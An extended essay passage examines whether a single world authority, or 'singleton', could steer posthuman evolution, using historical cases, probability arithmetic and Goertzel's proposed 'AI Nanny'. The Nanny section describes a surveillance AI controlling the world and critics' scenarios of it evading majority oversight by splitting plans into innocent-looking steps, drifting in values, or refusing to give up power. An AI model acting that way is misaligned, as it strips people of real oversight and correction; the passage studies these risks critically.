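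All these processes require somebody outside the state to have got something right. If every state had the same fault, no neighbour would overtake the others, and emigrants would have nowhere better to go. The processes Bostrom lists therefore explain how a divided world spreads good ideas and institutions, but whether division also helps to produce them is a historical question.

### Divided Europe and unified China

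China was technically ahead of Europe for much of the Middle Ages but far behind by the nineteenth century. China was usually a single empire, while Europe was split among dozens of states or more. *The Fractured Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) names Montesquieu and the modern historians Eric Jones, Joel Mokyr and Walter Scheidel among the many writers who have credited Europe's rise to competition among its states.

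In a 1742 essay, David Hume gave what is still perhaps the best explanation of how a loss of competition could lead to stagnation. He held that learning does best among neighbouring independent states that trade with one another. These states try to outdo each other, and their small size limits the power of any one ruler. Because they are jealous of their neighbours, they examine foreign taste and reasoning carefully before accepting them, so an error that becomes popular in one country may not spread to others. Hume thought China's sciences had advanced slowly because the empire had one language and one law. The authority of a teacher such as Confucius could spread throughout the empire, and few people dared to disagree.

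European history offers many examples. Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris, out of reach of his enemies in England, and John Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* as an exile in the Dutch Republic. Columbus found a sponsor in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. When the Ming court gave up its ocean voyages in the 1430s, the admirals had no other ruler in China to ask. On this account, no European ruler could refuse on behalf of the whole continent, so Europe's rulers did not need to be any wiser than China's.

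The timing is a problem for this argument. Europe had been divided since the fall of the western Roman Empire in the fifth century, yet it lagged behind China for most of the next thousand years. India was full of competing states in the eighteenth century and did not industrialise. China was often inventive while unified; woodblock printing and gunpowder, for example, both date from the Tang dynasty. Division may have helped Europe, but it was clearly not enough on its own, and a unified empire could stay inventive without it for long periods.

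Geography makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) model how states formed across Eurasia, using detailed data on terrain and farmland. In their model, Europe's mountains and other barriers are sufficient to keep it divided while China unifies, but they are not necessary, because the large area of very productive land in northern China leads to the same result. The model explains where states formed but does not test whether division caused innovation. If geography shaped these political boundaries, it may also have affected trade, farming and access to coal, so the two regions differed in much more than the number of their governments.

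Competition among states also led to wars such as the Thirty Years War, which killed millions of people in central Europe. Preventing such wars is one reason a singleton is attractive. The comparison gives some support to the view that independent states in close contact innovate more than a single empire does, but it isn't enough to establish how much more, because it covers only two cases, which historians chose because their outcomes were so different.

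### Tokugawa Japan

A singleton would be isolated as well as unified, and Armstrong thinks Tokugawa Japan is the most obvious precedent for this. The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. In the 1630s they forbade the Japanese to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, and they soon confined the only remaining Europeans, the Dutch, to a small island in Nagasaki harbour. They still allowed controlled trade with China and Korea. Japan had about 30 million people by the early eighteenth century, and it fought no major war, foreign or civil, for about two hundred years.

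Culture kept developing in Tokugawa Japan. This was the great age of kabuki theatre, haiku and the woodblock print, and Edo, now Tokyo, became one of the largest cities in the world. Technology advanced slowly. Farmers raised their yields and merchants in Osaka traded rice futures, but nobody built a steam engine. Japanese gunsmiths made firearms in huge numbers in the late sixteenth century, but their successors had improved them very little by 1850. Institutions changed least. The shoguns announced several rounds of reform, but these were mostly attempts to restore sound finances and old-fashioned morals, and they left the hereditary ranks in place.

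In 1853 a squadron of American warships demanded access to Japanese ports. The regime fell within fifteen years, and its successors abolished the feudal domains and most of the samurai's privileges in less than a decade. Nearly everything on Bostrom's list contributed to these changes. Other countries had overtaken Japan and threatened to intervene, and the reformers adopted foreign weapons and studied foreign constitutions. A stagnant singleton could not expect similar outside pressure to reform, because it would have no foreign rivals.

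Still, it was Japanese domains that overthrew the shogun, not foreigners. Japan had more than 250 domains, each with its own lord and treasury, and two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the revolt after putting their finances in order and buying modern arms. This internal variety meant that some people in Japan were able to replace the government, but the emergency and the guns came from abroad. Nobody knows whether the domains would eventually have forced a change without that emergency. Armstrong warns that none of the isolated societies he mentions closely resembles a singleton, and that history has no good example of the most useful case to study, a large, isolated and recent democracy.

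### Space as a substitute for rivals

Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck College, London, supports a federal world government but worries about its effect on culture. He first wrote about this in *Space, world government, and 'the end of history'* (1993), in response to the political theorist Francis Fukuyama. Fukuyama had argued that the world was converging on one kind of society, in which economic calculation would replace ideological struggle and people would produce neither art nor philosophy.

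Crawford (2017), in *Space, World Government, and a 'Vast Future' for Humanity*, accepts that a safer world might lose some of the purpose and adventure that national rivalry and war have arguably provided. He proposes space exploration as a non-destructive adventure that need never end. In *Widening Perspectives*, Crawford (2019) extends the argument to cultural diversity. He considers a federal world government well suited to preserving different cultures, but expects that cultures on Earth will probably keep growing more alike, and suggests that settlements on other planets could make up for the lost variety. He had already gone further in *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2014), which suggests that interstellar exploration may ultimately be the only way to avoid the stagnation that Fukuyama predicted.

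Japan's experience counts against that stronger claim. People there created new kinds of theatre, poetry and painting during more than two centuries of peace and closed borders. This does not prove that a whole planet could do the same for a million years, but Crawford has no example of a society that ran out of ideas for lack of a frontier.

Exploration would also bring new discoveries, but an empty planet has no rival society that could overtake a badly run government or take in its refugees. Only independent settlements could do that, and with such settlements in reach there would no longer be a singleton. Crawford himself does not want them to be fully independent. In *Brightening the Skies* he answers the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who fears that expansion into space will bring interplanetary war and totalitarian rule, by proposing federal government for the planets too. The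 settlements would then be provinces under the same top level of government as everyone else.

Space settlements might not be good places to escape to either, since a settler who falls out with the authorities cannot simply walk out of a pressurised dome. *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008) argues that the restraints on tyranny on Earth are weak or missing in space, and that settlements there could produce some of the worst tyrannies ever devised.

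The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, doubts that an advanced civilisation needs to expand at all. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) uses "empire" to mean a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy, not a world government. It contrasts this with a "city-state" that stays near its home star and works on using energy and information more efficiently. A city-state would keep learning and would watch the rest of the galaxy through tiny probes. If that is possible, a civilisation could stay at home without stagnating, and a singleton would have less need of Crawford's remedy. Ćirković also thinks an empire would be somewhat easier to turn totalitarian, because a ruler could use its large military and colonising forces against its own citizens.

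He is less helpful on rivalry. He quotes Hume's praise of neighbouring independent states, but a lone city-state around one star would have no neighbours. He also credits the long life of Chinese civilisation to an understanding of its limits, although China is the standard example of the drawbacks of unification. He admits that his historical arguments are his weakest. More basically, he claims that minds which no longer reproduce biologically will lose the urge to expand. If true, this would also remove much of the reason for a singleton. But Bostrom's argument requires only a few minds to keep that urge, since they would leave the most copies.

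### Keeping competition inside

Bostrom responded to the charge of stagnation by arguing that a singleton need not resemble a large human bureaucracy. He accepted that some kinds would be inefficient, and that the burden of their extra layers of administration might outweigh the gains from coordination. A minimal machine singleton, however, would leave inventors and artists alone. If it served its goals, it might use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the most successful, to increase diversity among its inhabitants. The different societies inside a good singleton would form what he called an internal ecology.

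An internal ecology could reproduce nearly everything on his list. One province could overtake another, people could move between them, and inventions and examples could spread. The central authority could intervene in a province that had gone badly wrong, perhaps with less harm than an invasion would cause. But the provinces could not correct the central authority, which by definition can defeat any threat to its supremacy. Satsuma and Chōshū could overthrow the shogun only because his government was not a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

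The singleton could also let people experiment with new kinds of mind and wait before intervening. At the yearly growth rates in the earlier example, a government could watch for generations before it taxed anyone. If the fitness-maximizers multiplied by copying, the government would have less than a year, which leaves little time to learn an experiment's effects.

People disagree about how strong the internal competition would have to be. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, two members of a rationalist discussion group argue about whether anything besides competition keeps large organisations working. One thinks that such organisations naturally become dysfunctional and that only competition prevents it. This member expects a government without rivals to decline until it can barely survive, and then to collapse when two crises come at once. The other replies that bands of hunter-gatherers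 often stayed functional because of their environment, with little competition from other bands. A commenter adds that foreign rivals do not seem to restrain corruption in the United States government, and credits domestic politics instead. If the commenter is right, honest elections might do much to restrain corruption in a world government. But the United States has always had rivals, so nobody has observed how its politics would develop without them.

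Suppose competition is needed, and the singleton lets its provinces compete by growth, with faster growers gaining territory and influence. One province spends a fifth of its earnings on concerts and holidays, while another, equally productive, wastes a fifth on useless officials. Competition by growth penalises both equally. At the growth rates used earlier, each grows at 4 per cent a year while an all-work province grows at 5, so each would lose a 99-to-1 lead over it in about 480 years.

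Weakening the competition does not help, because it protects bad institutions as much as it protects pleasures that slow growth. If the singleton removed nine-tenths of the difference in growth, the province with the concerts would keep its lead for about 4,800 years, but so would the province with the useless officials. Competition strong enough to remove bad institutions within a few centuries would remove the pleasures at the same rate.

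A subsidy for eudaemonic spending could separate leisure from waste, but someone would have to judge which was which. A wasteful province would have an incentive to classify its officials' pay as cultural spending. Another commenter on the chat recalls that Soviet rulers never got the recorded quantity of goods to match the actual quantity.

### Rules about what to compete for

The participant who thinks organisations need competition imagines a world government as a coordinating body above many small states. These states would compete fiercely, but the participant hopes they would do so only in economics, culture and athletics. Sports leagues already work somewhat like this. In American football, the National Football League caps what its teams may spend on players and gives the worst teams the first choice of new ones. Coaches who lose still get fired, but no team can use its victories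 to buy up all the others.

Economic competition is the doubtful part of that proposal because it favours fitness-maximizers. A safer rule would fix each province's territory and share of common resources, while letting people move freely and copy any practice they liked. A province could then become rich without taking anything from its neighbours. Provinces would compete for residents, who can tell concerts from useless officials, a difference that a growth rate doesn't measure. Pleasures would attract people and errors would put them off. In this respect, rules offer a way out of the dilemma.

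If a province's votes or resources depended on its population, a single upload could make a million copies of itself and move them in, so the singleton would have to count people in a way that copying could not inflate. Selection would also continue among the individuals inside each province, and somebody would still have to tax or restrain the fitness-maximizers there. The rules would therefore reduce the need for steering but not eliminate it. They would also be the only part of the system that competition did not test. If the singleton divided resources badly or counted people wrongly, the mistake would affect every province.

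Another weakness of competing for residents is that it rewards whatever residents like. A society may decline in ways its members do not mind or do not live long enough to notice.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson, Caplan's colleague in economics at George Mason University, has written about this kind of decline in recent essays on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He calls it cultural drift, in which a culture's values slowly change for the worse because too little selection acts on them. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that most societies were fairly well adapted until a few centuries ago, largely because their governments were too weak to manage much and left most of life to competition, which kept cultures evolving. Governments and other organisations have since grown much larger and more capable, and he fears that still stronger ones could let societies function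 with so little competition that their cultures would drift further into dysfunction.

Hanson also has a stake on the other side because he invented futarchy, a form of government in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He expects it to be far more competent than existing governments, and he says he can't think of a more promising solution to cultural drift. Voters would adopt some measurable long-term goal that a collapsing civilisation could not meet, and the markets would favour policies that prevented the collapse. Deliberate choice would drive adaptation as selection used to, but without the destruction. In the summary of another essay, Hanson writes that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

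In *Beware Competent World Govt* he admits that he had overlooked the most worrying case, a competent world government with the wrong goal. He had long feared that a world government might rot or forbid space colonisation, but had taken some comfort in thinking that existing forms of government were probably too incompetent to hold a world together for long. A world futarchy, however, might last. If its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it could be very good at preventing rivals, and cultural drift could meanwhile shrink humanity "comfortably toward extinction". He thinks a large regional futarchy with a better goal might be just what is needed to reach the stars.

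Hanson fears that a world with too little selection will not survive, while Bostrom fears that too much selection will eliminate everything worth preserving. Hanson uses "adaptive" in the biologist's sense, to describe a culture that survives and spreads. Bostrom's fitness-maximizers would be extremely adaptive in that sense, and he wants a singleton to hold them back. Hanson and Bostrom could both be right, at different times or about different traits. A singleton would then have to suppress selection against leisure and consciousness while finding some substitute for selection against foolish institutions.

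Futarchy could be part of that substitute, but its goal would have to be chosen by other means. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson expects strong governance to make some places much worse and others much better, and he is optimistic about the long run because the better places would win. His optimism depends on there being more than one separately governed place. A world government would choose its goal once for everybody, and if it chose badly, there would be no better-run society to replace it.

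## A single point of failure

A world authority could fail completely without a tyrant at its head. Honest officials under a liberal constitution might still protect the wrong things, make one bad decision that affected everybody, or let their institutions decay. Bostrom stated the objection briefly when he listed the disadvantages of a singleton, writing that "all the eggs are in one basket." He noted that states can turn bad too, but if a singleton does, a whole civilisation turns bad with it.

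Caplan feared rulers who want the wrong thing and whom nobody can remove. The basket objection applies even to rulers who would resign once shown their mistake, because the damage might be complete before anyone noticed. Elections give some protection against a would-be tyrant, but little against an error that most voters share.

### When one basket is worse than ten

Suppose ten societies each have a 10 per cent chance of losing everything of value within some period. If their failures are independent and do not spread, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. A single agency with the same 10 per cent chance of failing is a billion times more likely to lose everything.

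The average loss is the same in both cases, because one of the ten societies fails on average, taking a tenth of the total, while a single agency has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. But with ten societies there are nearly always survivors, who can resettle the ruins and find out what went wrong. This matters a great deal to anyone who thinks losing the entire future is much more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of the present.

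The comparison reverses if any one failure destroys everybody, as it might if a laboratory in one country released a sufficiently deadly plague. The world then survives only if all ten societies avoid failure, and the chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Ten societies now face a 65 per cent chance of total loss, against 10 per cent for the single agency. Containment does not have to break down every time for this to happen. If each failure has some chance *c* of spreading to everyone, the ten societies are as dangerous as the single agency when

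1 − (1 − 0.1*c*)^10 = 0.1, so *c* ≈ 0.105.

Failures that spread a little more than one time in ten are enough to cancel the whole advantage of division.

A shared cause of failure also weakens the objection. If something that would ruin all ten societies at once has a 5 per cent chance of happening, all ten fail about 5 per cent of the time, however independent they are otherwise. If the single agency's 10 per cent already includes this danger, division halves the risk instead of reducing it a billionfold. Some shared dangers make no difference to the choice. Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) gives vacuum decay as a possible example, since it would spread at the speed of light and might destroy every agency in its path, singleton or not. An arms race is a shared danger that a common authority could prevent, so it counts in a singleton's favour.

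The objection therefore holds where failures are contained and independent, and where a singleton is not much more reliable than the societies it replaces. Posthuman selection only partly meets these conditions because, on Bostrom's account, a society that lets fitness-maximizers multiply may eventually undo the work of all the others. If 200 countries each had a 99 per cent chance of restraining them, the chance of at least one failure would be about 87 per cent. Reducing that to 10 per cent would require each country to keep its own risk to about one in 1,900.

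But a country that restrained the wrong minds would mostly harm itself, and people elsewhere could see the result and do something different. A singleton thus makes fitness-maximizers less likely to escape control, but its mistakes in controlling them would do more harm. The 

risk of escape deserves more weight the faster the escape would spread. At the yearly growth rates used earlier, an untaxed neighbour would need centuries to leave other countries far behind, so they would have time to respond. If minds multiply by copying, those countries may have less than a year.

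### Protecting the wrong minds

Evolutionary steering requires somebody to decide which minds are eudaemonic. The hardest part is judging consciousness, because there is no agreed test for it, even in animals. An authority that drew the line too narrowly would tax conscious minds out of existence. If it drew the line too widely, it would subsidize machines that felt nothing and help bring about the mindless economy that Bostrom feared.

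Selection would make such errors worse over time. The levy in the earlier example held fitness-maximizers to the same 4 per cent growth as eudaemonic agents. Suppose the tax office recognises eudaemonic agents by certain outward signs, and some agents can produce those signs at no cost. These imitators pay no levy and reinvest everything, so their wealth grows at 5 per cent while everyone else's grows at 4. Starting with 1 per cent of all wealth, they own half after 480 years, just as the fitness-maximizers would have without a levy. If imitation costs them a tenth of their earnings, they need about 960 years.

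Inspecting a mind directly, as Bostrom suggests auditors might do, would help against crude imitation. But auditors can only look for what someone has told them to look for. If the definition is wrong, better inspection would only make the authority apply it more strictly.

Having many governments does not always prevent errors of this kind either. In 1750 nearly every powerful state permitted slavery. But because there were many governments, some could abolish slavery decades before others, and Britain then used its navy against the slave trade of other countries. A world authority founded in 1750 would quite possibly have written slavery into its basic law, and abolitionists would have had to persuade the whole world's government before they could free anyone.

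### Rulers who do not hear bad news

An authority might also blunder because nobody dares to tell it what is happening, a problem Caplan describes in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade the Soviet Union, and Hitler made his defeat certain by declaring war on the United States. Caplan blames the concentration of power, which let one man's quirks decide the fate of millions, and the fear that such power creates. In a totalitarian state, an official who warns of a coming disaster sounds like a dissenter and so risks seeming disloyal. The ruling party may think the extra disasters its subjects suffer are worth accepting to keep control.

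Neither example isolates the effect of fear. The warnings did reach Stalin, who took many of them for attempts to deceive him, and Hitler had little need of an informant to know that America was strong. Open societies have also missed attacks, as the United States did at Pearl Harbor in the same year. China's Great Leap Forward fits Caplan's mechanism better. Local officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain from the villages based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it, and the famine grew worse.

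Caplan concedes that totalitarian methods work well for goals that a government can reach by brute force or by concentrating its resources, citing Stalin's atomic bomb. He concludes that such regimes more often fail to see a disaster coming, but can sometimes respond more effectively than freer ones once they accept that the threat is real. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and everyone agreed about its orbit, even frightened officials might succeed in building the rocket needed to stop it.

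Posthuman selection is a much less visible danger. In the earlier example, the fitness-maximizers own only 2.6 per cent of all wealth after a century, and meanwhile everyone becomes richer. An official who raised the alarm would be predicting harm from a policy that seemed to be working. A closed regime is weak at this stage. Its strength helps only after it has admitted the problem, and by then copying may have left it little time.

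This kind of failure depends on fear, so it does not affect every singleton equally. In a democratic world republic with a free press, bad news might reach the government as promptly as in any existing democracy, though a disgraced official would have no foreign country from which to publish his evidence. A machine that did its own monitoring would rely on instruments instead of frightened subordinates, but it could miss whatever its designers had not thought to measure.

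### Selection inside the agency

Bostrom preferred a singleton to a local power because a singleton has no rivals, so selection could not act at any level above it. But selection could still act at many levels below, where ministries compete for budgets and factions compete for office, and the winners may be those who care least about anything except winning.

Bostrom saw part of this danger. He thought a singleton would have to regulate its domestic affairs to prevent any internal challenge to its constitution, and that this would presumably involve changing the fitness function for the agents inside it. He also warned, when discussing the free market, that non-eudaemonic agents might influence legislation. That warning applies equally to the government that is supposed to protect eudaemonic agents.

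Lobbying would be a serious problem. In the earlier example, the levy takes a fifth of the fitness-maximizers' gains, so they have a strong interest in abolishing it. If they succeed, the eudaemonic share of all wealth falls in the first year from 99 per cent to 98.99 per cent, and few people would make much effort to prevent so small a change. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with much at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little to lose, and this would be an extreme case. Defending the levy is a public good, like the survival of a worthwhile world, so most people would leave the work to others.

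He might reply that a singleton can, by definition, solve its internal coordination problems. But this definition gives less protection than it seems to, because an agency that fitness-maximizers had captured could still defeat every threat to its supremacy and control taxation. It would therefore still meet the definition of a singleton while being dangerous.

### Colonies beyond the reach of the police

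Settling other stars would make internal control much harder. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a distant colony could wait tens of thousands of years for a reply from Earth. Bostrom accepted that a singleton might have trouble enforcing its laws over such distances without breaking up, but considered this "at root a technical problem".

His solution was the built-in desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. Colonists would pass this desire on to their offspring, and the laws would require them to check those offspring more strictly as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could postpone large-scale colonisation until it could do this reliably.

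Even if the chance that any one colony defects approaches zero, some colony may still defect if the number of colonies rises just as quickly. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. With one colony at each and a one-in-a-million chance of defection per colony, about 100,000 colonies would defect. To keep the chance of even one defection below 1 per cent, the singleton would have to reduce the risk per colony to one in ten trillion. Engineers might manage that for copying errors, because they can compare copies as often as they like.

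But Bostrom argued against trying to prevent fitness-maximizers on the grounds that minds change unpredictably as they learn, and colonists would be learning for thousands of years. His proposal for colonies is more modest, though, since colonists would have to keep only one desire and could otherwise develop as they pleased. No one knows whether one desire can be fixed permanently in a mind that is free to change everything else.

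A civilisation could survive a single rebel colony if loyal colonies surrounded it. But even a neighbour only four light years away would learn of the revolt four years late and need at least four more years to send help. By then, a population of uploads that doubled every ten days could fill its whole planetary system. Each colony would therefore need its own police, able to act without waiting for orders. If all these police forces ran the same verified design, rebellions would be rare, but any flaw in the design would exist in every colony, and the distance between colonies would not protect against it.

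### Divided powers and late intervention

Since Bostrom allowed that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals, a defender can propose dividing its powers. Suppose three separate bodies examine every major decision, and each judges wrongly 10 per cent of the time. If all three must agree before the singleton acts, it adopts 0.1 per cent of harmful measures but fails to adopt 27 per cent of necessary ones. Under majority rule, both error rates are 2.8 per cent.

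These figures depend on the three bodies making their mistakes independently. Three courts whose judges had all studied the same false theory of consciousness would all make the same mistake. Dividing powers would help most against carelessness and corruption, and least against an error that the whole society accepted.

Bostrom also suggested a "safety pact" that a person could make before modifying his own mind. He would give someone he trusted the power to reverse the change if it turned him into something he would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself as overseer. A machine singleton might likewise keep an earlier version of itself with authority to cancel its revisions. This could catch gradual drift away from the founders' aims. But if those aims were mistaken from the beginning, the overseer would protect the mistake and might cancel an improvement.

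Bostrom had another safeguard in mind when he wrote that a singleton could permit experiments because it would still be able to intervene later. Later intervention can deal with problems among the governed if the singleton recognises them in time, but it doesn't help when the singleton itself is the problem. Storing copies of many kinds of mind would also help, since even a late correction could then restore people whom selection had removed, provided that someone who wanted to restore them was still there.

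### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The remaining safeguard is a time limit. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and the founder of two AI companies, worked out the best-known version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He was concerned with the Singularity rather than posthuman selection. The Singularity is a hoped-for or feared point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world. He argued that nobody knew how to make that outcome reliably good or could stop technology from advancing, and that each advance let small groups do more damage with less money and skill. He therefore proposed a machine that would keep the world under control while people worked on the problem.

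The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps by the margin that separates humans from apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control of a huge number of robots. Its designers would give it these goals and restraints:

- not to change its own goals;
- not to increase its intelligence rapidly;
- to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
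- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common necessities;
- to prevent any technology that would interfere with its other goals;
- not to do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance;
- to listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misreading its goals.

This machine would effectively be a singleton, and Goertzel conceded that setting one up would require a world government, "sort of". He found the idea odious, but compared it to government, which he also thought odious but necessary.

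Critics worried that the developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel replied that the developers had good reason not to, since people who suspected it might torture them for the password. He added that an open, international development process would reduce the danger further. Critics also cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that any AI system would seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that this applied to systems competing with rivals of similar strength, and that the Nanny would have no such rivals unless someone got past its defences or it met alien minds. Like Bostrom's argument that selection cannot act on a singleton from above, this answer depends on the system being supreme.

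Goertzel admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of listening to people who pointed out the misinterpretation. He called this a tough problem without a perfect solution, and advised getting a feel for how the machine worked before giving it too much power. He wrote only "Oops" in reply to another scenario he imagined, in which someone discovered a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny was switched on, when nobody could undo the mistake.

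The proposal met detailed criticism almost at once. *LINK* (Althaus 2011) brought it to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. The commenter jimrandomh thought it had some merit, and agreed that stopping an AI from improving itself was probably a good safeguard for a short period of testing. But he pointed out that a machine's values can drift even if nobody changes its program, because the world changes, and so do the definitions the machine uses to understand it. The same could happen to Bostrom's colonists, who might still want to obey the law but come to interpret it differently.

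He also found loopholes in the rule about majority opposition. Whether people object to a plan depends on how someone presents it, and the Nanny could influence the presentation. It could divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking steps, or choose a plan too complex for people to understand. People might also come to trust the Nanny so much that they stopped objecting to anything.

The instruction to accept correction seemed to him a security hole, because people who can argue a machine out of a mistake can also argue it into one. Any singleton has this problem. If its goals are fixed, errors in them last as long as it does, and if they can be revised, lobbyists and factions will try to revise them. He suggested that the Nanny might listen only to a small group of exceptionally good thinkers, provided they kept their sanity and values as they grew very old. The whole world would then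 depend on those few people.

Other critics thought Goertzel had underestimated the technical problem. He thought the Nanny would be much easier to build than Friendly AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman machine that stays benevolent as it improves itself. Vladimir Nesov thought the Nanny looked even harder, because it faced most of the same difficulties and also had to carry out a specific wish. According to GreaterWrong's reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon similarly argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had a point, because a machine that never redesigns itself does not have to keep its goals stable through redesign. But its makers would still have to state those goals correctly, and an error in them would affect everyone.

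A short time limit would avoid most of the long-run risk that a singleton makes a fatal mistake, provided that its term really ended. If the chance of such a mistake were one in 2,000 each year, a singleton would have about a 10 per cent chance of making one within 200 years, and more than a 99 per cent chance within 10,000.

Richard Kennaway, also writing on LessWrong, doubted that the Nanny would be temporary. He noted that Sir Robert Peel introduced Britain's income tax as a temporary measure in 1842, and that it still expires every year and Parliament renews it. Caplan had similarly observed that totalitarian movements often described their brutality as transitional, until the transition became "a way of life". Goertzel would say that a machine, unlike a politician, need not want to stay in power. But he also suggested relaunching the Nanny for another couple of hundred years if people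 had not solved the hard problems by the deadline. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers a Nanny that would either delay the Singularity or forestall it "eternally".

The deadline also conflicts with the ban on threatening technologies. As jimrandomh noted, the more intelligent AI meant to replace the Nanny would itself be such a technology, and somebody would have to research it and build prototypes. Carl Shulman, another commenter, suggested that the ban should probably cover only unauthorised or unsupervised work. The Nanny would then supervise building its own successor, and if it had misunderstood its goals, it might approve one that misunderstood them too.

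Even a handover on schedule would not spread the risk, because Goertzel's Nanny passes control of the world to another AI, which would also be a singleton. If the Nanny had been taxing fitness-maximizers and instead returned power to many independent governments, Bostrom's argument implies that competition would soon force those governments to drop the tax. At the growth rates given earlier, fitness-maximizers who had been held to 1 per cent of all wealth would own half of it 480 years later.

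## Who would have the right to steer evolution

Even if a singleton worked exactly as Bostrom hoped, with no tyrant, decay or fatal mistake, it would still tax some minds and subsidise others because of how they lived. The taxed minds could ask what gave it the right. Legitimacy is the right to rule, not just the power to. A city council and a protection racket can both take money from shopkeepers and keep a street safe, but the shopkeepers owe the money only to the council.

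Doubts about the legitimacy of steering evolution involve three questions: who authorised the agency to rule, who decides which ways of living count as eudaemonic, and what the agency owes to people who dissent or do not yet exist. A good answer to one may not help with the others. For example, a world parliament might have no right to define the good life even if it were fairly elected, and getting everybody to accept a definition would not entitle anyone to enforce it.

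A hypothetical town of 10,000 uploads, who own their computers and have no debts, holds a fair vote on whether to give up leisure permanently and copy themselves without limit, and 9,000 vote in favour. If those 9,000 double every ten days, there will be more than nine million of them after a hundred days, and only about one in a thousand will have voted on the plan. The 1,000 who voted against it will still live in the town. Bostrom's singleton would tax the majority heavily or forbid the plan.

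### "Noncoercive world government"

Bostrom met a version of the objection in November 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. *The Extropian Creed* describes the vast majority of them as radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, so they were likely to distrust a single agency with authority over everyone. Bostrom had told the list that a singleton might adopt many different goals, such as leaving humans and posthumans free to pursue their own aims without coercion. Peter McCluskey (1998) replied that "noncoercive world government" was an appropriate name for this. He added that the words sounded odd together, and that this probably showed how hard it would be to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires.

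Bostrom answered the same day that people can be free from coercion without having all their desires satisfied. This partly missed the point, since McCluskey seems to have meant Bostrom's own wishes for the singleton, not those of its inhabitants. But Bostrom also gave the example that if people were uploads, a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure one another, steal, or forcibly stop others from entering communities of their own.

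That singleton would protect the town. The 9,000 have formed a voluntary community, so nobody could use force to stop them, and they could not use force on the 1,000 either. The singleton in the 2004 essay would tax the same 9,000, although they had not injured or robbed anyone. Bostrom could say that a tax is not theft, but that depends on whether the collector has a right to it, and McCluskey's libertarian readers would have doubted that the singleton did.

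Robin Hanson said that Bostrom seemed to be describing what economists call Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. One could then describe the world as optimising something, instead of as a set of agents in conflict. This idea helps separate the parts of a singleton's work that everyone might authorise from the parts that some would refuse. Bostrom's example of waste came from a paper by Hanson about a race to colonise space, in which settlers burn up common resources to arrive first. An agreement to slow down could leave every racer better off, so all would have a reason to sign it.

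A levy on fitness-maximizers would leave them worse off. They want resources and copies of themselves, so a government could not compensate them without giving back what it took. They might still accept the levy as part of a larger bargain. If open conflict would waste half of all resources, a fitness-maximizer might gladly give up a fifth of its gains for peace. But the fitness-maximizers a singleton most needs to restrain are those that expect to win the conflict, and they would refuse.

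### Hagen and Wilson

The dispute became more personal in the autumn of 2004, after Bostrom told the SL4 mailing list that he had finished his essay. Sebastian Hagen, who thought he might turn himself into an all-work mind soon after uploading, pointed out that the policy would penalise some of his possible future selves. He admitted that this probably biased him. Still, he did not see why humour, love, dancing and the other activities on Bostrom's list had any bearing on the value of human life. He wanted to work for "whatever has objective moral relevance", and because he did not know what that was, his immediate aim was to apply more intelligence to finding out. The passages that Wilson quoted in his reply of 1 October amount to this argument:

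1. Only what matters objectively is worth pursuing.
2. Nobody yet knows what that is, and it will take more intelligence to find out.
3. A mind that did nothing but work might be better at finding out.
4. People who understand neither objective morality nor a posthuman society have no right to declare that society morally insignificant.
5. Evolutionary steering penalises some minds because its supporters have made that declaration.
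6. So its supporters have no right to steer, and steering may also delay the discovery of what matters.

Hagen defended the first premise with a kind of wager. He reasoned that if nothing matters objectively, nothing he does matters, so he could ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. The wager persuades only someone who already thinks value must be objective to count.

Wilson did not think so. He could find no goal in physics for Hagen to discover. If somebody had designed the universe, that would only raise the same question about the designer. His argument, put together from several parts of the message, goes like this:

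1. The universe has no goals of its own, so what is valuable depends on what minds want.
2. Minds want conflicting things, and unless some rule decides between them, whoever has the most resources wins.
3. Minds without leisure or subjective experience use resources more efficiently than minds that keep them.
4. So anyone who becomes such a mind, and is free to claim resources, reduces what is left for everyone else.
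5. Everyone whom a change of this kind affects should have a say in it.
6. So nobody should make the change unless everyone it might affect understands and approves of the consequences.

Wilson linked the last step to Eliezer Yudkowsky's scheme for finding out what humanity would want, which Wilson saw as the alternative to Bostrom's singleton.

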